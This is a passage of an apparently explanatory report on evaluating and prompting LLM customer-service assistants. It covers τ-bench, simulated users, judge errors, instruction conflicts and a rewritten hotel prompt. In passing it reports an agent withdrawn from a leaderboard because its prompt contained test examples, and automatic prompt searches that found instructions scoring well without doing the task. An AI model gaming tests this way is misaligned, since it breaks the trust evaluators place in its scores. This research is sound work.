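A model that is right 99% of the time therefore makes at least one mistake in about 40% of such conversations, and a model that is right 95% of the time makes at least one in nearly all of them. How much this matters depends on the mistake. An 85-word reply breaks the hotel's rule 2 but harms nobody, while a wrongly cancelled booking can leave a guest without a room.

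However, errors in real conversations tend to cluster. In ThReadMed-QA, GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The table shows how often each model was wrong just after a correct answer and just after a wrong one. It also shows average scores on the first and third questions, including scores from a version in which the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with the physician's.

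| Model | Wrong after correct | Wrong after wrong | First question | Third question | Third, with physician's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 38.6% | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 40.7% | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 35.1% | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3% | 44.1% | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 40.9% | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

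Clustering changes the arithmetic. Suppose that a model gets 5% of turns wrong overall, but 40% of the turns that follow an error. It must then get about 3.2% wrong after a good turn, and the share of fifty-turn conversations without an error is

0.95 × 0.9684⁴⁹ ≈ 0.20

This is well above 8%, although the average accuracy is the same, because the errors fall in fewer conversations. A tester needs both average accuracy and the share of flawless conversations to detect such clustering.

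Some patients' problems are hard from start to finish, and this is a likelier explanation for most of the clustering than the cascades Munnangi and Savage describe, in which one wrong answer leads to the next. Their control experiment replaced the models' answers with a physician's. If the models' mistakes caused later ones, this should have raised scores, but GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did significantly worse. Only Claude Haiku improved by a statistically significant amount.

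The control isn't perfect. The physicians' short answers may have prompted the models to be brief, which could have lowered their scores because the judge took off marks for missing safety advice. The researchers also didn't check the judge's marks against physicians' ratings. Still, the experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of harder questions for drift. All five models scored lower on the third question than on the first, and Munnangi and Savage attribute most of the decline to the follow-up questions. Li and colleagues had avoided this problem by asking the same test question at every round.

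### Repeated runs of the same task

A business also needs to know whether its assistant will handle the same request correctly every time. The standard test for this is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), released by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It gives an agent a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while GPT-4 plays customers of a shop or an airline. Each customer has instructions that the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The customer is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

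A run succeeds if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain the required information. The conversation can take any course, and no judge has to interpret it.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* repeated runs of a task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

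where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, and the final score averages it over tasks. With 6 successes in 8 runs and *k* = 4,

C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 ≈ 0.21

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. Coding tests often use pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of four must include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a hotel guest gets only one attempt.

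GPT-4o's scores from 2024 are out of date, but they show what pass^k adds. It succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate consistency from ability.

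Repeated runs vary the conversation's wording but not the customer's goal. A high pass^k therefore indicates that an agent copes with different versions of a planned situation, which is a weaker result than coping with an unplanned one. Yao and colleagues also revised each customer's instructions until the policy allowed only one outcome. This makes the scoring objective, but it rules out cases that the policy covers badly, such as the cancellation at turn 14.

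Sierra released a second version, τ²-bench, in June 2025. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it added telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as when a caller and a support agent troubleshoot together. Sierra released the third version, τ³-bench, in March 2026, adding tests on large collections of company documents and tests for live voice conversations, and correcting faults in the older tasks. A separate extension, τ-trait, is more relevant to unplanned turns. It varies the simulated customers' personas to see whether agents cope with more diverse behaviour, according to *CAST* (2026).

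Examples from public tests can also end up in the systems being tested. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, withdrew one agent's results because the demonstrations in the agent's prompt included examples from the test.

### Inventing unexpected messages

In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) wrote unexpected messages to test a chatbot that trainee counsellors can practise on. The chatbot plays a client, such as a mother who suspects that her son smokes marijuana. Of the 164 test cases, 54 end with a message that would be unusual in a counselling session, and these messages fall into six categories. The researchers call them "prompt attacks" but wrote them to simulate faults that might occur in real conversations.

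| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Out of context | "Which is the longest river in the world?" |
| Unethical advice | Lock the son in until he tells the truth |
| Toxicity | "Don't waste my time." |
| Very long input | A long text about formalities, with questions at the end |
| Unusual style | A question rewritten in poetic or very colloquial language |
| Noise | A normal question followed by "and true is true", over and over |

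Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinTOD*, ran a similar stress test on a system that handles tasks such as bookings. They simulated thirty conversations for each of three kinds of odd message: nonsense ("I want to travel to space"), requests outside the system's job ("What is the weather today?") and rudeness ("You are so slow, hurry up!"). Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 5. Running on GPT-5.1, the system averaged 4.82 for keeping to the task, 4.59 for declining or redirecting gracefully, 4.95 for safety and 4.34 for naturalness.

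Zhang and colleagues credit the system's structure for these scores. One component extracts the details of the request from each message. An odd message contains none, so the record doesn't change and the system asks for whatever is still missing. This works well when a guest asks about the weather. But if a guest wrote that her father had died, the same mechanism could lead the system to ask for her arrival date, and it might still score highly for keeping to the task.

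Most of the messages in both tests are obviously odd. No category covers a user who changes a requirement, adds a detail late or presents a case that the rules handle badly. Such messages can look ordinary, which makes them harder for testers to invent.

A tester can find some of them by working from the rules. The hotel's five rules make ten pairs, and the tester can ask what kind of guest would have trouble with both rules in each pair. For example, rule 4 lets only the person who made a booking cancel it, and rule 5 requires cheerfulness. A guest who has trouble with both may well be trying to cancel for a relative who is ill or has died. Pairing each rule with each of the seven kinds of unanticipated turn gives another 35 combinations. Many will lead nowhere, but a tester can go through them all in an afternoon.

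### Errors by the judge

To check their judge, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one reply that was supposed to satisfy the constraint and one that was supposed to violate it. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, recognised 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant replies. The other three candidates were also better at recognising violations than compliant replies.

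This judge therefore makes models look worse than they are. A model that never broke a rule would score about 88% with one rule in force. With three rules, if the judge's errors were independent, it would score

0.883³ ≈ 0.69

That may partly explain why accuracy in SEQUOR started lower with three rules than with one. The judge's errors have less effect on the measured decline over fifty turns, since they reduce the scores at turn 1 and turn 50 by about the same factor. They would lower a count of flawless conversations far more. With one rule and independent errors, the judge would mark all fifty turns as correct in only 0.2% of the perfect model's conversations.

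This check has weaknesses. The researchers inspected only some of the replies by hand, so a few of those counted as compliant may have broken the constraint, and the judge may have been right to fail them. A model told to violate a constraint also tends to do so blatantly, while a real lapse at turn 30 may be slight. In DriftBench, where many violations were subtle, human raters found more than twice as many violations as an LLM judge did. Judges can be too strict on one test and too lenient on another, so testers have to check them on the rules and replies used in each test.

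Scoring by database avoids these errors but measures something narrower than what customers care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench and then rated their conversations. Participants considered 70.6% of the runs that automatic scoring counted as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs it counted as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

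Customers' ratings and the automatic score can both be misleading. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, and some may blame the agent for correctly refusing what the policy forbids. But participants gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency and overall quality whether the automatic score was a pass or a fail. The hotel assistant could cancel the right room, charge the right fee and still send the bereaved woman an appalling message.

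Using a language model to rate the experience doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations higher than the participants did on how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again, but it slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task.

### Simulated and real customers

Zhou and colleagues also compared the participants with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent in every run. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, and the agent's success rate with some of them reached 77.8%. The table compares messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, with messages from people.

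| Share of messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The researchers counted these features with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages are approximate, but the differences are large. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong, while simulators politely tried another way.

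Simulators also tended to give too much information at once. A typical person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. An agent that deals only with such simulated customers gets little practice with details that arrive late.

More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically, and four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour were no better. Prompting didn't help in a small trial either. Given a description of the study's findings and asked to behave accordingly on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini moved closer to real people on some features, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

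Even these participants were probably more orderly than a company's actual customers. They were paid to play a role from written instructions, and none of them stood to lose a flight or a refund, so the 63.6% may still be too high for real customers.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers make some tasks easier than real people do and others harder. They chose 18 shop tasks based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with customers also played by GPT-4o. They included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate in simulation was 50%. When participants in the United States played the customers, it was 45.2%. The overall difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. With participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but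 only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. The average gap across the six groups of tasks, ignoring direction, was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of that gap is a statistical effect. With only five runs, some tasks must have failed every time through bad luck, and they would have improved in a rerun with any customer. This selection effect explains less of the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks, which should have scored nearer 50% or 60% in a rerun.

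The average for the United States also combines groups of users with different results. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. The simulator's results were also further from those of the African American Vernacular English speakers than from those of the other group. A test with a single simulated customer would not have shown the difference between the groups.

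### A check against ordinary use

Records of real use can show whether tests resemble the conversations people have. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, sampled at random over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, an Anthropic tool labelled the conversations and gave the Stanford researchers only aggregate statistics.

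Most of these conversations were much shorter than fifty turns. The average length rose from 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for those with the highest stakes. If errors on each turn are independent, a model with 95% accuracy per turn would complete twelve turns without an error in 54% of conversations, and a model with 99% accuracy would do so in 89%. Compounding errors are therefore already a problem at ordinary lengths. Fifty-turn tests are relevant to the minority of conversations that run long, but we can't tell from the averages how large that minority is.

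By these labels, 49.7% of conversations had friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The model alone was the source in 38.6% of these cases, usually because of something it couldn't do. In 42.0%, problems on both sides compounded, typically when the user left something out and the model misread the request. The user alone was the source in 19.4%, nearly always through an incomplete request. Only 0.6% involved a user with adversarial intent. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic had removed up to 5% of the sample for breaking its usage policies. Even so, incomplete requests caused trouble far more often than attacks did.

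Real users also corrected the misunderstanding directly in about half of the conversations with friction, for instance by supplying missing material or pointing out a mistake, and they rephrased the request in another 22.3%. SEQUOR's users do neither, and τ-bench's simulated customers were quicker than people to try a different approach. When users challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases. A test without such corrections will miss many of the recoveries that happen in practice, and any new errors the corrections cause.

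The labels may be unreliable. For each label, Shao and colleagues compared a language model's choices with their own on ten conversations from another collection. The model agreed with the researchers 56% of the time at first, and they revised the labeling instructions until it matched them on all ten. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

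Group statistics also can't show whether friction becomes more common as a conversation goes on. And because people use Claude.ai as a general assistant, under Anthropic's own instructions, only a hotel's own transcripts could show how often its guests depart from what its prompt was written for.

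## Writing prompts for cases that were not foreseen

A prompt's author can't write a rule for a message nobody imagined, but can still help the model handle one by explaining what the hotel wants to achieve, when each rule applies, which rule takes priority in a conflict, and what to do when no rule fits. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend most of this in their developer guides. Both companies probably see far more prompts than any researcher does, but they rarely give figures to support their advice.

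### Reasons and scope

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to its current models, recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Its example starts with "NEVER use ellipses", which covers only ellipses. The improved version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. A model could infer from this that it should also avoid a row of asterisks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* likewise reports that this model tends to do better when it knows the purpose of a request. Neither guide reports how much difference a reason makes.

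A reason can also give users something to argue with. If the hotel explains its fee by saying that it can rarely resell a room at short notice, a guest may reply that the hotel is full and has a waiting list, and the model may conclude that the fee no longer applies. If a rule should hold even when its reason doesn't apply, the prompt needs to state that next to the reason.

The evidence is better for spelling out when a rule applies. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, models guessed fewer than a quarter of the conditional requirements that a prompt left out, so prompt writers can't expect models to supply them. Anthropic's guide includes a detailed example of instructions for applications whose users may ask about medicine doses. In one version, the instructions apply only when a user who isn't a healthcare professional asking for work says the medicine is for a child. The instructions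 explain that a small error can seriously harm an infant. If a doctor has prescribed the medicine, the prescription label takes precedence. If the model can't find the product's label, it gives no dose and refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

Anthropic tells developers to copy this block exactly and publishes different wordings for different models, which suggests that a rule tested carefully on one model may not work as well on another.

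Rule 5 of the hotel prompt requires cheerfulness and a sales offer in every reply, whatever the situation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises against broad labels like "friendly" or "empathetic" and suggests describing the choices behind them, such as when to acknowledge a problem and whether a sign-off is appropriate.

### Detailed rules or general principles

Adding conditions and exceptions makes a prompt longer, and authors disagree about how far to go. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* criticizes both engineers who write brittle if-then logic for every situation and those who give guidance so vague that the model can't tell what they want. It advises against filling a prompt with "a laundry list of edge cases" and recommends a varied set of typical examples instead.

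Detailed rules are easier to test than principles, since a tester can check whether a reply has fewer than 80 words but will struggle to check whether it is considerate. Rules also help the hotel treat guests equally, and staff can point to them in a dispute. But they don't cover situations their author didn't think of. A principle such as "treat guests in distress as a good receptionist would" covers many more situations, but the model has to decide what it means in each one. Yang and colleagues found that behaviour left to the model varied with the rest of the prompt and sometimes changed when the provider updated the model. If the prompt gives only a principle, one bereaved guest might pay the fee while another doesn't.

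In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. The company calls these ranges directional and says that results will vary. The figures support removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. An author can do that and keep every distinct rule, so the figures don't show that principles work better than rules. Yang and colleagues' results also favour shorter prompts, since models followed each requirement less reliably when a prompt stated nineteen of them.

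Anthropic says that a short instruction to be brief works as well on Claude Fable 5 as a list of habits to avoid. It also says that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse. But some evidence favours detailed prompts. Murray and colleagues found that the long system prompts from Anthropic's applications made bizarre failures much rarer, although they couldn't tell whether the content or the length was responsible.

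Those prompts also show that Anthropic does include edge cases in practice. In *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes the "case statement juggling" needed to serve so many kinds of user. One line that he calls a hot fix is an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The instruction does come with a reason, that such words make Claude sound insincere, so the model could extend the ban to "frankly".

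OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* sensibly reserves words such as "always" and "never" for requirements that must hold in every case, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as when to ask a question, it recommends decision rules that tell the model what to base the choice on. To sort the hotel's rules this way, a prompt writer can ask whether the hotel would still want each one followed in the worst case anyone can think of. The check on who may cancel a booking probably passes this test, but "without exceptions" in rule 3 fails it unless the hotel wants to charge the dead man's family.

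Strong wording can also cause problems. Anthropic warns that phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use a tool too often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports that the team behind the code editor Cursor had a similar problem. An instruction to "be THOROUGH" had helped older models, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when it already knew enough.

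### Deciding which rule wins

Instructions can seem compatible until a user's situation brings them into conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide describes an assistant that schedules clinic appointments. Under its prompt, the assistant must look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but must also send anyone with urgent symptoms to the emergency number immediately. These instructions conflict only in an emergency. The assistant also must not book without the patient's recorded consent, yet must give urgent patients a same-day slot without contacting them. OpenAI says that contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it puts effort into trying to reconcile them.

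OpenAI fixed the first conflict by telling the model to skip the lookup in an emergency. For the second, it told the model to inform the patient before assigning the slot. Informing someone isn't the same as getting consent, so OpenAI arguably left a weaker version of that conflict in place even though it was looking for contradictions.

If the prompt's author leaves a conflict between instructions in place, their order can determine which one the model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built a test called WhoWins that keeps the text of conflicting instructions the same and changes only how they reach the model. In one scenario, each instruction requires a different style of capitalisation for the same field names, so a reply can follow only one. The 1,080 scenarios also cover choosing tools, saving files, ordering steps and refusing actions. The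 researchers ran 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, and used software to score nearly 1.9 million replies.

The table shows how often replies followed the earlier of two competing instructions, counting only replies that followed either one. Each range covers all the models and reasoning settings in a family. In the last column, the deployer's instruction is in the system prompt and the competing one comes later, from a user, a tool or a saved note.

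| Family | Both in the system prompt | In two user messages | System prompt against a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 64–76% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77–89% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 67–71% | 53% | 63–76% |

(For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models, the system prompt is technically a developer message.)

When two instructions in a system prompt conflicted, models in every family usually followed the first. Prompt writers should therefore put the more important rule first, which takes no extra effort. When a later message conflicted with the system prompt, only the gpt-oss models usually followed the system prompt, and OpenAI had trained them to rank instructions by role. That result excludes replies in which the model took no action. When Laddha and colleagues included those replies, the larger gpt-oss model followed the system prompt 51% of the time and the smaller one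 35%.

When the task was to call a tool or save a file and two instructions competed, every model followed the one at the start less often if it was in the real system prompt than if it was labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. This is not clear evidence against putting rules in a system prompt, because these models' software also puts the tool descriptions there, so the text around the instruction changed along with its role. The drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, which involved no such tools. Sending the instruction after the competing one helped Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, which is relevant to reminders during a conversation.

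Prompt writers can also rank instructions by priority. WhoWins tested this by numbering each instruction from 1 to 6 and telling the model that lower numbers take priority. Qwen3.5-122B obeyed the ranking in 76% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, or 95% with reasoning. But no model tested kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of all usable replies. A general priority rule therefore helps but isn't dependable, and a writer who already knows of a conflict does better to rewrite the conflicting rules.

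Most of these instructions were a single line of synthetic text, and none of the models was a leading commercial one. The conflicts were also arbitrary, since no capitalisation style is better than another. But a hotel's rules and a guest's requests differ in plausibility, and that may affect which a model follows.

### Conflicts that models don't mention

A deployer can't count on a model to report a conflict between its instructions. In WhoWins, a search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9% of replies to a pair of conflicting instructions mentioned or hedged about the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with conflicts inside a single request, such as one for an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o replied without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases.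 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the models tested but mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. In 36% it asked the user what to do, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

The models stayed silent even though they could detect conflicting constraints. When He and colleagues asked directly whether a request contained them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an average F1 score of 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.5%. A prompt writer can therefore have a capable model search the prompt for contradictions before any guest sees it.

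Such a search will probably miss conflicts like the hotel's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts between constraints of the same type, such as two lengths, but 74.6% on conflicts between different types. The hotel's rules are of different types, and their text contains no contradiction, because a fee, an identity check and a cheerful tone clash only when someone has died. Asking the model for situations may work better, for example by having it describe a guest for whom rules 3 and 5 would together produce a terrible reply.

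### A default for everything else

Even carefully written rules will not cover every message. The template in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide therefore ends with "stop rules", which specify when the model should retry, use a fallback, abstain, ask or stop.

OpenAI's recent guides focus more on preventing unnecessary questions than on encouraging useful ones. *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, and that unclear or conflicting guidance can make it pause too early. The GPT-5.6 guide warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can lead to needless requests for approval. A sample instruction in *Using GPT-6.2* lets the model stop for clarification only if the task changes significantly, something blocks it, the user has to make a decision, or the next action would be destructive or irreversible. For smaller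 uncertainties, the model should state its assumption and continue.

These guides mostly have in mind a person who assigns work and can answer questions about it. A hotel guest is in a different position. She can say which night she means, but she can't say whether the hotel wants to charge her family. The right default depends on who has the missing information:

| What is missing | Default |
|---|---|
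| A fact that the guest knows | Ask for it |
| Nothing, but the request isn't the hotel's business | Decline |
| A decision that only the hotel can make | Hand over to staff |

A prompt needs to define carefully when the assistant should hand a conversation over to a person. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide includes a prompt under which a shop's assistant transfers a customer to a person only if the request is beyond the assistant's available actions. This rule covers requests the assistant can't carry out, but it doesn't help at turn 14, where the assistant can cancel a room and has to decide whether it should.

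A model may also fail to follow a written default. Anthropic says its recommended block of instructions for agents that handle payments "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and advises having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. If an agent must never pay, it should have a tool that only submits a payment request. A hotel could similarly let the assistant cancel a booking only after the hotel's software has matched the guest's name and booking number. Without a match, the assistant could only file a request with staff.

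### Examples with contrasts and labels

Anthropic recommends examples that resemble real use, cover edge cases and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. It also warns against long lists of edge cases. A prompt writer can follow both recommendations by choosing a few edge cases that each illustrate something general.

Experiments also support the advice to use contrasting examples. Tong and colleagues found that models did far better when the examples pointed to a single rule, and Si and colleagues found that attaching a short explanation to each example helped GPT-3 pick the intended rule. Such an explanation takes one line to write.

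For the hotel, this means pairing the cancelled meeting with another late cancellation that needs a different reply, such as one from a guest who has just gone into hospital. The first example could be labelled "ordinary reason, so quote the fee", and the second "serious reason, so the duty manager decides". Because both guests cancel late, only the reason can explain the different replies.

### The hotel prompt, rewritten

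The following version applies these choices. It opens with its purpose: "You help guests book, change and cancel stays at this hotel, and you answer their questions about it. The hotel wants every guest to get correct answers and considerate treatment, especially when something has gone wrong." Seven rules follow.

1. Change or cancel a booking only for the guest who made it, after checking the name and booking number. This stops strangers from cancelling other people's rooms. If someone else asks, take the details and pass the request to the duty manager.
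2. Cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival. After that the fee is the first night, because the hotel can rarely resell the room. Never waive the fee yourself. If a guest has a serious reason to need an exception, don't quote the fee. The duty manager will decide.
3. Help only with this hotel and the guest's stay. Decline anything else politely, in one sentence.
4. Keep replies under 80 words, because most guests read them on a phone. You may write more if a guest asks for the full terms or asks several questions at once.
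5. Be friendly in a way that suits the guest's situation. Offer another stay only after an ordinary booking, change or cancellation.
6. If two rules conflict, follow the one with the lower number.
7. If no rule fits, ask for any missing fact that would change your answer. If the hotel would have to decide, hand over to the duty manager and tell the guest.

The identity check now comes first and tone comes fifth, so the order of the rules matches their priority. The sample dialogues now include two contrasting cancellations, one for a meeting and one for a hospital stay, instead of a single cancellation. Neither the rules nor the samples mention death.

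The two prompts require different things when the woman asks the assistant at turn 14 to cancel her father's room:

| Decision | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the room? | No, she didn't make the booking | No, pass the request on |
| Fee | The first night, without exceptions | Don't quote it, the manager decides |
| Tone | Cheerful | Suited to a bereavement |
| Closing offer | Another stay | None |
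| Next step | None | Take the details and hand over |

A reply that obeyed the original prompt might read: "Only the guest who made a booking can cancel it, and cancelling now costs the first night. Would you like to book another stay?" Under the rewritten prompt, the assistant could write: "I'm so sorry about your father. I've asked our duty manager to take care of his room, and they will contact you. Any changes you want to make to the other rooms can wait until you're ready."

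The new rule 5 also changes the turns before this one. Under the original prompt, thirteen replies in a row would have ended with a sales offer, and a model that copies its own replies might add another. With the new rule, answers about parking and breakfast end without an offer, so the model has a weaker pattern to copy.

No prompt can guarantee the better reply, and the rewrite has drawbacks. It works only if a duty manager is available and the software actually sends the request. "Serious reason" is open to interpretation, and some guests will say that a missed train counts. If the hotel defines the term too broadly, its staff will spend too much time on messages the assistant could have handled. The rewrite is also more than twice as long as the original, although most of the added text narrows or explains existing rules.

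More importantly, this prompt has an unfair advantage at turn 14, because its author knew about the father's death when writing it. Leaving out the word "death" only partly corrects for that. A fair test needs a message that didn't influence the rewrite. For example, a woman might ask which room her former husband has booked for next weekend. Rule 1 restricts who may change or cancel a booking, but not who may ask about one. The question concerns the hotel, so a helpful model might answer it.

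### Revising against held-out conversations

Anthropic suggests starting with a minimal prompt, testing it on the best available model, and adding instructions and examples for the failures that appear. However, each addition may fix little beyond the conversation that prompted it. For example, "don't offer another stay after a death" covers the father, but not the guest in hospital or the couple who have just called off their wedding.

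A revision routine can guard against this by hiding some unexpected conversations from the author. Before the author revises the prompt, a colleague writes a set of these conversations, for instance by combining rules with the kinds of unanticipated turn, and sets about half aside for testing. Conversations about the same kind of situation should all go in the same half. If the author revises the prompt using a conversation about a guest's death and then tests it on another guest's death described in different words, success shows little about how the prompt will handle a different surprise.

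The author then works only with the visible half. After each failure, the author should ask what the case has in common with others and change the most general rule that would fix it. OpenAI also recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. The tests should include ordinary conversations too, and count every needless question or handover as a failure. Otherwise, a prompt could score well by sending every guest to the duty manager.

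Each conversation needs several runs. In WhoWins, even a forecast based on earlier results for the same kinds of source in the same order correctly predicted which instruction the model would follow in only 44–70% of replies. Laddha and colleagues therefore recommend testing each conflict across several scenarios and replies.

The author tests the prompt on the held-out half of the conversations only when they think the prompt is finished. If the test reveals failures and the author revises the prompt to fix them, those conversations become part of the visible set, and the next version needs new held-out conversations.

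Without that second half, the scores will be too high even if the author never writes a rule for a specific test. Suppose an author tries 20 versions of a prompt on 50 conversations, and every version would really handle 70% of such conversations. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

The best of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will score about

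0.70 + 1.87 × 0.065 ≈ 0.82

although it is no better than the others. The inflation will be smaller if the versions tend to fail the same conversations, but it grows with the number of versions.

Automatic tuning makes this problem worse because software can try hundreds of versions and find instructions that score well without doing the intended task. When Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues searched for instructions for finding rhymes, the winning ones mostly told the model to repeat the word it was given. A search at the hotel that rewarded short, polite replies with the correct fee might produce instructions that are just as useless to a grieving guest.

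Asking a model to repair a prompt carries a milder form of the same risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide reports that several users have put such revisions into production. Its sample request describes one desired behaviour and one undesired one, then asks for minimal edits that keep the rest of the prompt intact. This is a good way to fix a known failure, but repeating it often enough will produce the list of edge cases that Anthropic warns against.

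## Managing the conversation while it runs

The hotel's software reassembles the model's input before every reply, so a developer can have it repeat some text or leave other text out. The software can also check each reply before the guest sees it. A developer who runs the model on their own machines can also change how it chooses tokens. None of these methods requires retraining the model, and each suits a different cause of failure.

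| Cause | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| The system prompt loses influence over time | Repeat it, or raise its weight as the model writes |
| Details arrive in separate messages | Restate them together |
| The model copies its earlier replies | Remove, shorten or isolate those replies |
| Too many rules compete | Send only the rules that apply now |
| The user's instructions override the prompt's | Lower the weight of the user's text during a conflict |
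| The model slips occasionally | Check each reply before sending it |

None of these methods fills a gap in the prompt.

### Restating what the user has said

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues tested two ways of restating details that the user had given piece by piece. RECAP adds one last message that lists everything the user has said. SNOWBALL repeats all the earlier details at every turn and adds the new one. The table gives average scores on the four tasks whose answers are marked right or wrong.

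| Model | Full instruction | One list | Sharded | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's. SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%. (The paper gives 15–20% for SNOWBALL, which fits only GPT-4o.)

RECAP did better but is hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. A hotel guest, for example, doesn't announce that she has no more details to add. The hotel's software could instead restate everything just before an important step, such as confirming a booking, though Laban and colleagues didn't test this.

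The final message in RECAP contains the same details as the single list, and the model gets an extra attempt at the task. If the earlier conversation did no harm, RECAP should score at least as high as the list. It scored 18 points lower with GPT-4o-mini and 14 lower with GPT-4o, so restating the details doesn't cancel the effect of the earlier replies.

### Reminders of the system prompt

Software can also repeat the deployer's instructions. Li and colleagues reinserted the system prompt before some of the user's messages, hidden from the user. This reduced drift, especially late in the conversation, but the copies took up a lot of the input. Repeating the prompt more often also lowered the model's score on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that the researchers asked partway through a conversation.

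Occasional reminders help too. Dongre and colleagues had models play customers and reminded them of their goals at turns 4 and 7. Divergence from the reference model fell by up to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, and an LLM judge's ratings of the three models rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Most models improved immediately after a reminder, but in some cases they later drifted again.

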